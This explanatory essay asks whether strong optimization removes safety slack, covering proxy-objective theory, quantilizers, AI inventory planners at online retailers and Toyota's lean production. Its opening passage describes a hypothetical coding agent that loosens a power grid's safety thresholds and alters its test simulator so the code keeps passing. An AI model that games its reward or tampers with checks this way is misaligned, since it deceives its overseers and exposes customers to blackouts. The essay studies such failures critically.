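*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, argues that perfect knowledge would make a planner more dangerous rather than solve these problems. In their model, a consequentialist objective scores only outcomes, regardless of the actions that produced them. The true reward expresses how much the designer values each outcome, and the planner maximizes a proxy reward that approximates it. The mutual information between the two rewards measures how much the proxy reveals about the true reward, and is roughly the number of bits that the designer must supply.

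In one example, a coding agent maintains a power grid's software. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing its tests. The agent scores very well on both measures, but the grid has lost the margin that protected it from a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to manage this, because it would struggle to get even one change to the code accepted.

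The utility could forbid the agent to touch the thresholds or the simulator. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can usually rule out any particular failure after identifying it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In the simplest version of their proof, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, a share *p* of outcomes is safe, and the planner can bring about any given outcome with probability *a*. If the result is to be safe with probability *v*, the proxy must carry at least this many bits:

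$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{a}\left[\,v\log_2\frac{v}{p} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-p}\,\right]$$

The bracket grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/*a* appears because the planner cannot achieve most outcomes, so the designer in effect has to describe many safe ones before including one that is achievable.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The designer must fix the objective in advance, and the planner must know its environment and find the best plan for the proxy. An outcome's desirability must be unrelated to whether the planner can reach it, and learning that one outcome is good or bad must reveal nothing about how good any other is.

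The size of the bound depends on guesses about *a* and *p*. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, the planner can reach a given outcome one time in a million, and the designer wants a safe result half the time, the formula gives about 4 million bits. Any utility could supply that half megabyte, but this is a lower bound, so more might be needed. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger numbers by supposing one safe outcome might take terabytes to describe and the designer might need millions or billions of them.

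The last condition is also hard to accept for power cuts, since an owner who dislikes a blackout in one city will dislike one in the next. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would stay about as high, because similar outcomes are probably about equally hard to reach. That is plausible for narrow groups, but much less so for one as broad as "the grid kept its winter reserve", because a capable planner could nearly always achieve some outcome of that kind. The proof shows how a good objective can fail, but a real grid may not meet its conditions.

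Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the planner keep learning what people want, partly by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. This is better than waiting for harm to appear, because a question about loosening a safety threshold takes an hour of an engineer's time, while a blackout could cost billions. But frequent questions reduce the savings from automation, and the engineer has to understand what she is approving.

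### Planners that stop short of the best plan

A weaker planner may do less harm with the same flawed objective. The limited planner that Marklund and colleagues study maximizes

$$\lambda \times (\text{expected proxy reward}) - (\text{distance from a default policy})$$

where the default policy uses no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes, and λ sets how hard the planner optimizes. As long as some default policies are better than others, then for any positive amount of information, however small, there is some proxy and some λ with which the planner improves on the default. Their theorem proves only that such a pair exists. It gives no method for finding λ, no assurance that the company's own proxy is one of the good ones, and no minimum size for the improvement. In practice, developers limit optimization by keeping a system close to an earlier model or by ending its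 training early, and both methods also limit what the system can achieve.

Economists have long recommended something similar for people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that an employer may do better by weakening the rewards for work that is easy to measure. A school might pay teachers a fixed salary instead of by test scores, so that they don't neglect teaching creative problem-solving. A utility could similarly reward its planner less for saving fuel, but it would then miss some savings that would have done no harm.

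Satisficing means accepting any option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. Ben-Haim's version chooses the most robust of the acceptable plans. Without such a rule, a satisficing planner keeps slack only by luck, since a very lean plan may also meet the standard. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions the further objection that a satisficing system might build a maximizer, because maximizing is a very effective way to meet a standard.

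The announcement presents Jessica Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans that human dispatchers would make, ranks them by the objective and picks at random from the top share *q*. No plan can be more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was among the dispatchers. If they would choose a plan with no winter reserve on one day in 10,000, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would choose it on at most one day in 1,000, while a maximizer might choose it every day.

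Quantilizers can protect slack without a complete list of it. If dispatchers habitually keep reserves that nobody has written down, the quantilizer will usually keep them too. But the protection weakens as the decision is repeated. If the quantilizer leaves out the winter reserve one day in 1,000, the chance that it does so at least once in a year is about 31%, compared with 4% for the dispatchers. MIRI reports that Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

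*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, using flawed objectives and demonstrations by human players. In all three, quantilizers outperformed systems that maximized the flawed objective. A quantilizer clearly outperformed plain imitation of the players only in the task with a hopping robot, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. A utility might therefore gain little from using a quantilizer instead of copying its dispatchers. Carey also shows that the theoretical guarantee requires a limit on how far the objective can underestimate a plan's true value. Objectives that leave out blackouts mostly overestimate that value, so this condition may well hold for reserves.

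The harder problem is finding a distribution worth trusting, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) also raises. If dispatchers have already cut their reserves, the quantilizer will learn that habit from them, and records from mild years contain few examples of good decisions in a severe freeze. Once the quantilizer runs the grid, dispatchers will also make fewer decisions it could learn from.

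## What AI planners do with buffers in trials and in use

A planner that copies human dispatchers also copies their mistakes, and people are not especially good at choosing buffers. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, had people play the newsvendor and told them how likely each level of demand was. The players ordered too close to average demand, which meant too little when a shortage cost more than a surplus and too much when it cost less. In the earlier example, where a shortage costs 19 times as much as a surplus, a player with this habit would keep too small a buffer, stocking somewhere between the average of 100 and the best level of 133.

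An AI planner that holds more or less stock than the human planner it replaced may therefore be correcting an error. Checking this requires measuring shortages as well as stock.

### Automated ordering at three retailers

Most of the field evidence comes from online retailers, which record every sale and can give some products to an AI planner while the old system handles the rest. Amazon, Alibaba and JD.com had all published trials by 2023, and each has published a later one. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka and colleagues, 2022) reports a first trial at Amazon, and *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2023) adds two more. Alibaba's 2023 work dealt mainly with suppliers who delivered less than the company ordered during the COVID-19 pandemic. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the planner that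 followed, which since October 2025 has ordered every product that Alibaba itself stocks and sells on its shopping site Tmall. *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports JD.com's latest trial.

All the planners are neural networks that learned by placing orders in simulations of past demand. Each trial compared them with the retailer's existing automated system.

| Trial | Objective | Size | Average stock | Shortages |
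|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first | Profit | 10,000 products, 26 weeks | −12% | Not reported; revenue unchanged |
| Amazon, second | Profit | Thousands of products, several months | +11.1% | Not reported; sales +3.4% |
| Amazon, third | Profit | Thousands of products, several months | +3.3% | Not reported; sales +1.8% |
| Alibaba, July 2024 | Few stockouts, fast turnover | 10% of imported products | −9.5 days of sales | Stockout rate −0.83 points |
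| Alibaba, April 2025 | Few stockouts, fast turnover | All imported and 87% of domestic products | −1 day (imported), −2 days (domestic) | No distinguishable change |
| JD.com, September 2025 | Low holding and stockout costs | 331 snack products, 30 days | −4.1 days of sales | In-stock rate +0.47 points |

Stock and shortages both fell in Alibaba's pilot, and JD.com's planner kept products on the shelf slightly more often with less stock. So less slack need not mean less protection against ordinary variation in demand. The size of these gains is less certain, partly because both companies chose which products to test. Alibaba picked products that its old system handled badly, and the later rollout to almost all products cut stock much less. JD.com's managers favored products whose automated orders staff rarely changed. Compared with similar products in the same month, the in-stock rate rose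 by 2.29 points, but most of that gain disappeared once Zhao and colleagues adjusted for differences that already existed a year earlier. They excluded stockouts from the trial's results because JD.com could not observe the sales it had lost.

### Changing the planner while the objective stays fixed

Alibaba's tests on past data come close to showing whether slack falls when only the optimizer improves. Xie and colleagues trained several planners on the same objective, using sales from July to September 2024, and tested them on 5,000 products from February to April 2025. The objective combined the stockout rate (the share of days on which a product runs out) with turnover time (average stock divided by average daily sales). One percentage point of stockouts counted as much as about two days of turnover time.

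The planner that Alibaba eventually deployed has two built-in inventory rules. The network sets a target for total stock by weighting recent and forecast demand, and the planner orders the difference between that target and the stock already on hand or on its way. The table compares this planner with three alternatives. The last column adds the two measures, using Alibaba's exchange rate between them.

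| Planner | Stockout rate (points) | Turnover time (days) | Combined loss (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed planner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different training method, with a stock target | +2.2 | −2.8 | +1.6 |
| Different training method, no built-in rules | +2.1 | −1.3 | +3.0 |
| Deployed planner's training method, no built-in rules | +10.1 | +6.1 | +26.3 |

The worst planner held the most stock and still ran out most often, because it had the wrong products in the wrong places. Replacing it with any of the others would reduce both slack and shortages. But moving from the second-best planner to the best would add 2.8 days of stock. When the objective counts shortages, a better optimizer may hold more or less slack, depending on what the previous one got wrong.

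This is evidence against the claim that stronger optimization removes slack whatever the objective, although only for the everyday variation in demand that these data contain. An AI planner is also not necessarily a stronger optimizer. The result in the bottom row is poor, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly reports that on some classic inventory problems, this kind of training matched good simple rules only after extensive tuning.

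### How a better model of deliveries brought stock back

Across the Amazon trials, the objective stayed almost the same, but the simulation behind the planner changed. The planner maximized revenue from sales minus the cost of buying stock, with later profits counting somewhat less. The simulation behind the first trial assumed that suppliers always delivered everything Amazon ordered. *Deep Inventory Management* warned in a footnote that this assumption could mislead, because a policy that always buys more might do better when deliveries fall short, simply because it holds more buffer.

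Real suppliers often sent only part of an order, or sent it in several shipments. Andaz and colleagues built a model of such deliveries and retrained the planner on it. In a simulation, the new planner placed larger orders than the old one, particularly for products with unreliable suppliers. It earned 17.8% more than a newsvendor rule, compared with 9.6% for the old planner. In the live trials that followed, stock rose instead of falling.

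A better forecast cut the newsvendor's buffer, but better information increases a buffer when it reveals a hazard that the plan had left out. At Amazon, the existing objective already rewarded slack, so the planner needed information about failed deliveries rather than extra weight on slack. The live trials are weaker evidence for this than the simulation, because they ran separately and because Andaz and colleagues expected the planner in the third trial to hold about as much stock as the existing system.

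JD.com had a similar problem with sales promotions. Its planner learned mostly from routine weeks and stocked too little for the surge in demand. Zhao and colleagues then trained it further on a small set of decisions by human experts. In a test on data from a past promotion, this restored some of the stock that the planner had cut. Compared with JD.com's existing system, the planner's savings on holding costs fell from 3.7% to 1.5%, but its savings on stockout costs rose from 14.0% to 17.6%, and its savings on total cost rose from 9.9% to 11.2%. Because total cost fell by JD.com's own measure, the experts had corrected a planning mistake rather than persuaded the company to pay for extra safety.

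None of the field trials changed only the objective. Alibaba's system would make such an experiment easy, because managers set targets for service and turnover and the software turns them into weights in the planner's objective. Before the new system, the company prioritized availability for bestsellers and turnover for slow-moving products. A retailer has reason to pay for slack where running out would lose it many sales.

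### Disruptions too rare for a trial

None of the trials in the table had a reported disruption unlike the data the planner learned from, which is unsurprising because the trials were short. If a severe disruption starts about once in ten years, the chance that one starts during a 26-week trial is about 5%, and during a 30-day trial it is below 1%. The data for Amazon's simulated comparison ended on 1 February 2020, weeks before the pandemic disrupted deliveries worldwide.

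Alibaba's training schedule adds to the problem. The company aims to retrain its planner every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data, which keeps it up to date with fashions and seasons. But a given 90-day window has only about a 2.5% chance of including the start of a once-in-ten-years disruption, and data from a real crisis would drop out of the training set about three months later. The simulation also treats delivery times as fixed, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a planner trained this way may hold too little stock if delivery times are highly random.

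For Alibaba, cutting the stock was probably still the right decision. The company estimates that its planner removed 350 million yuan of stock and saved 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. If that stock would have been useful only in a disruption that comes once in twenty years, it would have to save Alibaba 266 million yuan each time to be worth keeping. The profit on 350 million yuan of goods would rarely be that large, and most shoppers can buy a similar product elsewhere. If the goods were hospital drugs or water-treatment chemicals, the seller's calculation would leave out most of the harm from a shortage.

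The trials may also overstate an AI planner's effect, even in calm periods. All of them except Alibaba's rollout compared products under the new planner with products under the old one, and the two groups shared warehouses. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) shows that when products compete for limited capacity, this design exaggerates the effect if the two systems predict different average levels of demand. If the systems differ mainly in the spread of their forecast errors, the bias disappears in large trials.

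### Language models as stock managers

Researchers have also begun to give ordering decisions to language models, which work from a written description of the problem. These tests make it easier to change the objective and the model separately. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,320 inventory problems to Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini. The goal was always to maximize profit, but the profit margin and the cost of holding stock varied, so some problems called for a large buffer and others for a small one. Some also included sudden jumps in demand or orders that never arrived.

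The models handled unexpected changes better than a standard inventory formula did. They detected jumps in demand and lost orders, which the formula could not, but they sometimes treated random variation as a real change. When used alone, they were worse than the formula at adjusting stock to the balance between margin and holding cost. An owner who raises the penalty for shortages therefore can't rely on such a model to add the right amount of buffer. The best automated results came from giving the model the formula's recommendation and letting it change the number. On a scale where higher means more profit, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.538 this way, compared with 0.494 alone and 0.445 for the formula.

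Baek and colleagues then added people to the system in a classroom experiment with 69 participants and three of the problems. Participants who saw the model's recommendation and reasoning before placing each order scored 0.534, while the same system scored 0.482 without them. They helped most when the model had failed to account for something, such as a lost order. Participants who could only give the model general guidance every four periods scored 0.464, which was no better than the model alone. If this holds outside the classroom, a company that replaces its planners with an occasional supervisor would still pay for human backup but get little of the protection.

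Changing an agent's instructions can also change the buffer, sometimes in a direction the owner might not expect. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), language models playing the newsvendor game ordered close to the most profitable quantity, whereas human players' orders varied widely from round to round. Telling the models to seek risk made them order more. In this game, the seller loses money on extra stock if demand is low, so ordering more is the riskier choice. A drug warehouse manager who tells an agent to avoid risk might therefore get a smaller buffer, because the agent would be guarding against unsold stock rather than a shortage for patients. The framing of the task could matter too. *AIM-Bench* (2025) tests this by presenting the same ordering decisions in terms of either profits or losses, which should make no difference to a planner that only calculates the best buffer.

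Language models can also increase the need for slack elsewhere in a supply chain. In the beer game, a classic exercise, a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each order from the next, and small changes in customer demand grow into large swings at the factory. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) used the game to study language-model agents whose shared goal was to meet demand at the lowest total cost. The agents' orders could vary between runs even with identical customer demand and stock levels.

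A supplier can't distinguish this randomness from uncertain demand. Suppose a wholesaler faces demand with a standard deviation of 20 and holds a buffer of 33 units because shortages are costly. If its retailers' AI agents add independent random variation with a standard deviation of 15, the total standard deviation rises to 25 and the best buffer to 41 units. The retailers might report lower stocks while the wholesaler has to hold more.

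### When many planners make the same mistake

A trial at one retailer also cannot show what happens when its competitors use similar systems. During the trial, the other firms still have their old buffers and make different mistakes, so when one firm runs short, a supplier with spare stock can usually help. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) warns that companies with similar data and optimization methods could all turn to the same suppliers, trucks or stocks at once, though it offers no evidence that this has happened. Metzger works for SAP, which sells business software, so the warning doesn't come from an opponent of automation.

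A formula in Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, a student essay on AI errors in office work, shows why it could matter. If each of *n* decision-makers fails with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is

$$\operatorname{Var} = n\,p(1-p)\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

If 100 firms each have a 2% chance of running out of a vital part in a given month, two run out on average, whatever the correlation between their failures. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is 1.4, and a month with ten failures would be very rare. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 4.6 and a month with ten failures becomes far more likely, although each firm's own record would look the same in both cases.

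Hatmi also simulated an organization of 200 employees who increasingly defer to the same AI. Average errors fell by 38%, while the worst quarterly losses rose by 56%. The simulation assumes that the AI becomes less reliable in the same quarters that a crisis strikes, and this assumption accounts for some of the increase. Spreading the work over several AI vendors cut the worst losses by about 15%.

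Errors can also be shared within a single company. Alibaba used to train separate models for different groups of products and needed a dedicated team of scientists to maintain them. It now uses one model for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake in that model could leave many unrelated products understocked in the same week.

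## Lean production as designed and as cost cutting

Factories ran with very little stock decades before any retailer trained an AI planner. Toyota developed the best-known method, and firms elsewhere copied it as lean production, often for different reasons. If the same techniques left Toyota better protected than its imitators, the techniques alone cannot explain the difference.

### How Toyota's system worked

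The engineer Taiichi Ohno began developing Toyota's production system in the 1940s. Toyota sold too few cars to copy the long production runs of American carmakers, so Ohno needed a cheap way to make small batches. *To Pull or Not to Pull* (Hopp and Spearman, 2004) traces the method through Ohno's book, where he describes two pillars. Just-in-time production means each stage makes only the parts the next stage needs, when it needs them. Autonomation, or "automation with a human touch", includes stopping the line when a fault occurs until someone corrects it.

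Ohno took the idea for just-in-time supply from American supermarkets, which restock a shelf after customers take items from it. Toyota's version uses a card, called a kanban, for each container of parts. When workers at one station take a container, its card goes back to the station that made the parts and authorizes one replacement. Without a card, that station has to stop, even if its workers, machines and materials are ready. The number of cards therefore caps the stock, so with ten cards and 20 parts in each container, the stock between two stations can never exceed 200 parts.

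Small batches make sense only if workers can quickly switch a machine from one part to another. Changing over a large press took Toyota two to three hours in 1945, 15 minutes in 1962 and sometimes only 3 minutes by 1971.

The system aims to remove *muda* (waste), *mura* (unevenness) and *muri* (overburden), according to UEN Pressbooks' *Taiichi Ohno*. Inventory is one of Ohno's seven kinds of waste, along with overproduction, waiting and defects. A manager who looks only for waste may see a worker's spare ten minutes as something to cut, and overlook that the worker would be overburdened without them when a part doesn't fit.

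### Why Toyota lowered its stocks

Advocates of the system often compare stock to the water in a river. Lowering the water exposes the rocks, which stand for problems in the factory. Suppose a machine starts drilling holes in the wrong place, and the next station uses 50 of its parts an hour:

1. With 200 good parts waiting between the stations, the next worker reaches the first bad part after four hours. By then, another 200 bad parts are waiting behind it.
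2. A manager takes away nine of the ten cards, which leaves 20 parts. The worker now finds the fault after 24 minutes, with only 20 bad parts in the queue.
3. The line soon runs out of good parts and stops, so engineers have to find out what is wrong with the drill.
4. Once they have repaired it, the line can run as smoothly with 20 parts as it used to with 200. The manager can then lower the stock again to find the next problem.

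The stoppage in the third step costs money, and Toyota accepted that cost to get the repair. According to *Notes from Toyota Production System* (2018), Ohno advised managers to correct mistakes immediately, because rushing past a problem "causes work loss later". He also wanted people at the lowest possible level to decide when to stop production. If a firm takes away the cards but discourages workers from stopping the line, it loses the stock without getting the faulty drill repaired.

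### The slack Toyota kept

Hopp and Spearman argue that something must always absorb variability in a production system, and that there are only three kinds of buffer that can do it. Toyota used all three:

| Buffer | How it absorbs a disturbance | Toyota's version |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Stored parts replace those that fail to arrive | A small stock, which the kanban cards limit |
| Capacity | Machines or staff do extra work after a setback | Two-hour gaps between shifts, and helpers on the line |
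| Time | Customers wait longer | A level schedule that postpones some orders |

When most car plants ran three shifts a day, Toyota ran two ten-hour shifts, each followed by two hours of maintenance. If a fault stopped the line for an hour, the shift could make up the lost cars during the maintenance period. Toyota had in effect replaced stock with spare capacity. If a firm cuts its stock without adding another buffer, its customers wait longer, and that delay becomes the buffer. If customers then cancel their orders, the firm's machines stand idle.

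Leveled production reduced the variability that the buffers had to absorb. *Principle 4*, a chapter of *The Toyota Way*, recommends leveling the schedule before introducing the other techniques, even if some customers have to wait briefly. Ohno objected to hiring people in good years and laying them off in bad ones. In a passage in Athenarium's *Enduring lessons in business, production, and management from Taiichi Ohno*, he told managers to identify surplus workers and use them well.

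Fujita (1983), in *生産効率化への若干の考察*, a Japanese study of production efficiency, observed that Toyota's measures for its workers all served to lower costs and improve quality. Toyota also gave up slack it no longer needed. Hopp and Spearman write that as its processes became more regular, it reduced its spare capacity until its plants ran close to their limit. The newsvendor model predicts this reduction when variability falls and the objective stays the same.

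### How "lean" came to mean less stock

John Krafcik, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the term "lean production" in a 1988 article, *Triumph of the Lean Production System*, which contrasted "lean" factories with "buffered" ones. According to Lean Blog's *Who Coined Lean Production?* (2013), an endnote cites earlier work that had called the same two types "fragile" and "robust". Krafcik wrote mainly about Toyota's management policies and much less about individual tools.

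James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos brought the idea to a much larger audience in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990). They compared American, European and Japanese car manufacturing and concluded that the Japanese methods, especially Toyota's, were far better. Womack and Jones later turned the system into advice for other industries. According to *strategy+business*, they always focused on one of Toyota's principles, the removal of waste.

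The advice became simpler as it spread. In *Lean Thinking* (1996), Womack and Jones wrote that nobody should produce anything until a customer asks for it. Hopp and Spearman point out that, under this rule, Ohno's supermarket would wait for a customer's order before stocking its shelves. The aluminum company Alcoa told its staff to "produce for use, not for inventory", although its factories mostly used kanban, which keeps a small stock ready. Holding less stock was easier to measure than solving problems, and it quickly improved a firm's return on assets.

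Toyota shares some of the blame. The first English paper on the system, *Toyota production system and Kanban system* (Sugimori, Kusunoki and colleagues, 1977), described keeping stock to a minimum as part of just-in-time production. Ohno later claimed that Toyota had chosen misleading terms so that American competitors would not understand what it was doing.

Hopp and Spearman prefer to define lean production as production with the lowest cost of buffering, which can mean holding more stock. Spearman and Hopp give the example of Moog, a precision valve maker that one of them advised. Moog's lead times were so long that it risked losing customers. After removing obvious waste, it increased its stock of components, and lead times fell from 16–20 weeks to less than 4. It then made assembly more regular, which allowed it to reduce the stock again.

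They also say that most lean programs never get beyond removing obvious waste. They base this on popular books, company statements and their own teaching, which are better evidence of how managers talked about lean production than of how many factories lost protection.

### The Aisin fire of 1997

On 1 February 1997, a fire at a factory of the parts maker Aisin Seiki destroyed the production lines for a brake valve, about the size of a cigarette pack, that nearly every Toyota needed. Aisin made 32,500 of these valves a day for Toyota and other carmakers, and Toyota had no other supplier for them. *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) reconstructs the aftermath from interviews at six of the companies involved.

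Toyota had about two days' stock. On Monday it announced the closure of 20 of its 30 assembly lines, and by Tuesday almost the whole group had stopped. By then, 62 firms, including Toyota itself, had agreed to make the valves on general-purpose machines, and about 150 others helped indirectly. Most had never made the part, and one, a sewing-machine company, had never made car parts. A small supplier began volume production on Tuesday, and the first plants reopened on Thursday. By 10 February, all of Toyota's assembly plants were working normally, although Aisin was still making less than a tenth of the valves.

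The fire initially reduced Toyota's output by about 70,000 cars and its revenue by about 160 billion yen. Toyota said it made up most of the cars through overtime and holiday shifts, but Nishiguchi and Beaudet still expected losses of 20 to 30 billion yen.

No company they interviewed planned to abandon just-in-time production. A car has more than 30,000 parts, and they judged that a safety stock of every one would cost too much. A rough calculation supports them. If parts make up half of a car's price and holding stock costs 10% of its value each year, five extra days' stock of every part would cost Toyota about 9 billion yen a year. That would pay off only if a fire like this happened every two or three years. But five days' stock of the brake valve alone would cost at most 23 million yen a year, and would be worth holding even if it prevented only 10 billion yen of losses once in 400 years.

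Toyota's own profits therefore justified a larger stock of this valve. CommerceNet's *Toyota Manages Quick Recovery from Fire*, a copy of a press report from the time, quotes a Toyota manager who called it a "calculated risk" to rely on one supplier and hold almost no stock. But Toyota admitted that its calculation had not included fire. The objective counted lost production, but the planners had overlooked one cause of it, much as Amazon's first simulation overlooked failed deliveries.

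Nishiguchi and Beaudet argue that just-in-time production also helped Toyota recover. With little stock, even routine faults become small crises, so suppliers learn to solve problems quickly and together. This is plausible, but their study has no comparison group of suppliers that held large stocks. The suppliers also had strong reasons to help, since many were losing millions of yen a day while Toyota was closed, and they wanted its future business.

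### Chip stocks and the shortage of 2021

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 did far more damage. Toyota's production in April was 78% lower than a year earlier, and production outside Japan took six months to return to normal. Toyota estimated that the disaster might affect its supply of more than 1,200 parts and materials. It chose 500 priority items that needed more protection, which avoided the expense of stocking everything.

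Computer chips were on the list because they take a long time to order and make. *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* (Shirouzu) reports that Toyota required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth, depending on the delivery time. In 2021, Toyota's finance chief gave a lower figure of one to four months, according to Supply Chain Dive. Toyota also built a database of its suppliers and their suppliers. Fortune (2021) reports that this cut the time to find the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours.

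Chips ran short when demand for electronics rose during the pandemic. By March 2021, Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford, Honda and Stellantis had slowed or suspended some production, while Toyota had increased its output and raised its profit forecast by 54%. In the second quarter, Toyota sold more cars in the United States than General Motors for the first time (Fortune, 2022).

The chip stocks were probably not the only reason. Toyota had designed and made some of its own chips for three decades, had financial ties to the chipmaker Renesas and gave suppliers production plans for months ahead. Its agreements also gave it priority, so one electronics supplier had to serve Toyota first when supplies ran short. Such priority only leaves fewer chips for other buyers during a shortage, whereas stocks built up in advance increase the total available to the industry.

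Toyota's protection also had limits. In February 2021, another earthquake disrupted its suppliers, and Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Toyota would partly halt 14 production lines at nine plants for two to four days. The chip shortage eventually reached Toyota too. Autocar's *Inside the industry* describes it as the first carmaker to return to full production capacity after the crisis, so it must have fallen below capacity. If chip deliveries fall by a quarter, four months' stock fills the gap for 16 months and one month's stock for four.

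### Who held the buffers

Critics can fairly say that Toyota's original system was fragile and relied on other people for much of its slack. When Toyota stopped production in 1997, hundreds of suppliers had to stop too. Its workers made up the lost production in the evenings and on holidays, so their free time served as part of its spare capacity. Most of the chip stocks that protected Toyota in the 2021 shortage belonged to parts makers, chipmakers and traders.

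Toyota paid for some of this. After the fire, it gave its direct suppliers a sum equal to 1% of their sales to Toyota for that quarter, more than 15 billion yen in total, and most of them promised to pass on much of the money to their own suppliers. It also helps pay for the chip stocks by returning part of the yearly price cuts it demands. Shirouzu gives no amounts, so suppliers may still bear some of the cost. A buffer at a supplier can protect a carmaker as well as one in its own warehouse, and may be better placed there if several factories can use it. But a study of Toyota's own stock alone would miss both this protection and who pays for it.

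### How far objectives explain the difference

The history counts against the claim that strong optimization removes slack regardless of the objective. Few firms have worked harder than Toyota to remove waste, yet it added months of chip stocks when it saw a reason to. Moog also added stock as part of a lean program. Firms that treated low stock as the goal had no such reason to rebuild their stocks.

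It is less clear that Toyota's objective changed in 2011. A Toyota spokesman called the chip plan "a classic lean solution", because low stocks had always been meant to reveal risks and bottlenecks. On his account, the objective stayed the same and the company learned about a hazard. This fits the objective explanation, but it also supports the harder part of the optimization explanation, since Toyota had run for decades with too little protection against events its planners had not considered. Low stocks can reveal problems that recur every week in a factory, but they cannot reveal a fire or a tsunami in advance.

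Comparing Toyota with its imitators is also a weak test, because they differed in skill, supplier relations and exposure to lower-cost rivals as well as in their aims. Carmakers are a favorable case for the explanation based on firms' objectives. A carmaker that runs out of chips loses the sales itself, so its own losses can justify keeping a stock, whereas most of the loss from a power cut falls on the utility's customers.

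## Quarterly earnings targets and return on assets

Firms that copied Toyota by cutting their inventory soon had a higher return on assets, which is a firm's profit divided by the value of what it owns. Boards and investors often judge managers by this ratio. Holding a reserve lowers it, because maintaining the reserve reduces the firm's profit and the reserve itself adds to the firm's assets.

### How a reserve lowers the reported return

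A firm with a profit of 10 and assets of 100 has a return of 10%. Suppose it adds a spare unit worth 10 that costs 0.5 a year to maintain:

$$\frac{10 - 0.5}{100 + 10} = 8.6\%$$

Now suppose a disruption strikes in one year out of twenty and costs the firm 40 if it has no spare. The spare then saves an average of 2 a year and costs 0.5 a year, so it earns 15% a year on its price of 10. This return is higher than that of the rest of the business, but the accounts will rarely show it.

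| Return on assets | Without the spare | With the spare |
|---|---|---|
| Calm year (19 in 20) | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Year with a disruption | −30.0% | 8.6% |
| Long-run average | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| Chance of reaching 10% in a given year | 95% | 0% |

Even in a year with a disruption, the protected firm's accounts show the usual 8.6% and don't record the loss it avoided. An investor would have to compare the firm with an unprotected competitor to see what the spare was worth.

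Bonuses and short tenures make the problem worse. Suppose a manager earns a bonus whenever the return reaches 10%, plans to leave after five years, and would lose her job if a disruption struck an unprotected plant. She never gets a bonus if she keeps the spare, but if she sells it, she collects 4.3 bonuses on average and has a 77% chance of leaving before a disruption. The board could solve this by setting her a target of 8.6%, but it would need to know what the spare was for.

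The ratio is also higher when a firm keeps old equipment instead of replacing it. Accountants write down the value of a machine each year, so a spare bought long ago may add almost nothing to the firm's recorded assets. Keeping the old spare lowers the return only from 10% to 9.5%, while replacing it with a new one lowers the return to 8.6%, even if the old one no longer starts.

A target for earnings alone counts the running costs of the spare unit but not its value, so it puts more pressure on maintenance and staff than on equipment the firm already owns.

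### What finance chiefs say they would give up

The best-known evidence on earnings targets comes from *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), which is based on a survey of 401 financial executives in late 2003 and interviews with 20 more. 78% said they would give up economic value for smooth earnings, though most of these would accept only a small sacrifice and 2% a large one. To meet an earnings target, 80% would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even at a small cost in value.

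Executives preferred these real cuts to legal accounting adjustments, perhaps because the Enron scandal had made any accounting adjustment look like fraud. This preference is bad for reserves because accounting adjustments, unlike real cuts, leave equipment such as pumps unaffected. But the survey grouped maintenance with research and advertising, and an executive willing to cut advertising might still maintain the pumps.

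The executives said they were motivated by the share price, since they expected investors to punish a missed target severely. Graham and colleagues found only modest evidence that bonuses drive such decisions. Executives may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they would harm the company for a bonus, so the survey probably understates the role of pay.

A preference for smooth earnings can favor slack. In the example, the firm with the spare has perfectly steady returns. A finance chief who worries about earnings swings has good reason to hold a buffer against those that come every year, but much less reason to hold one against a disruption that will probably come after she has left.

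### What firms do when they are close to a target

Sugata Roychowdhury's *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* (2006) looked for such behavior in company accounts. He selected American firms whose annual profit was between zero and 0.5% of their assets, because many of them had probably worked to avoid reporting a loss. Their discretionary spending was unusually low and their production costs were unusually high for their industry and year. The method cannot prove intent in any one firm, and the sample excludes regulated industries, which include most utilities.

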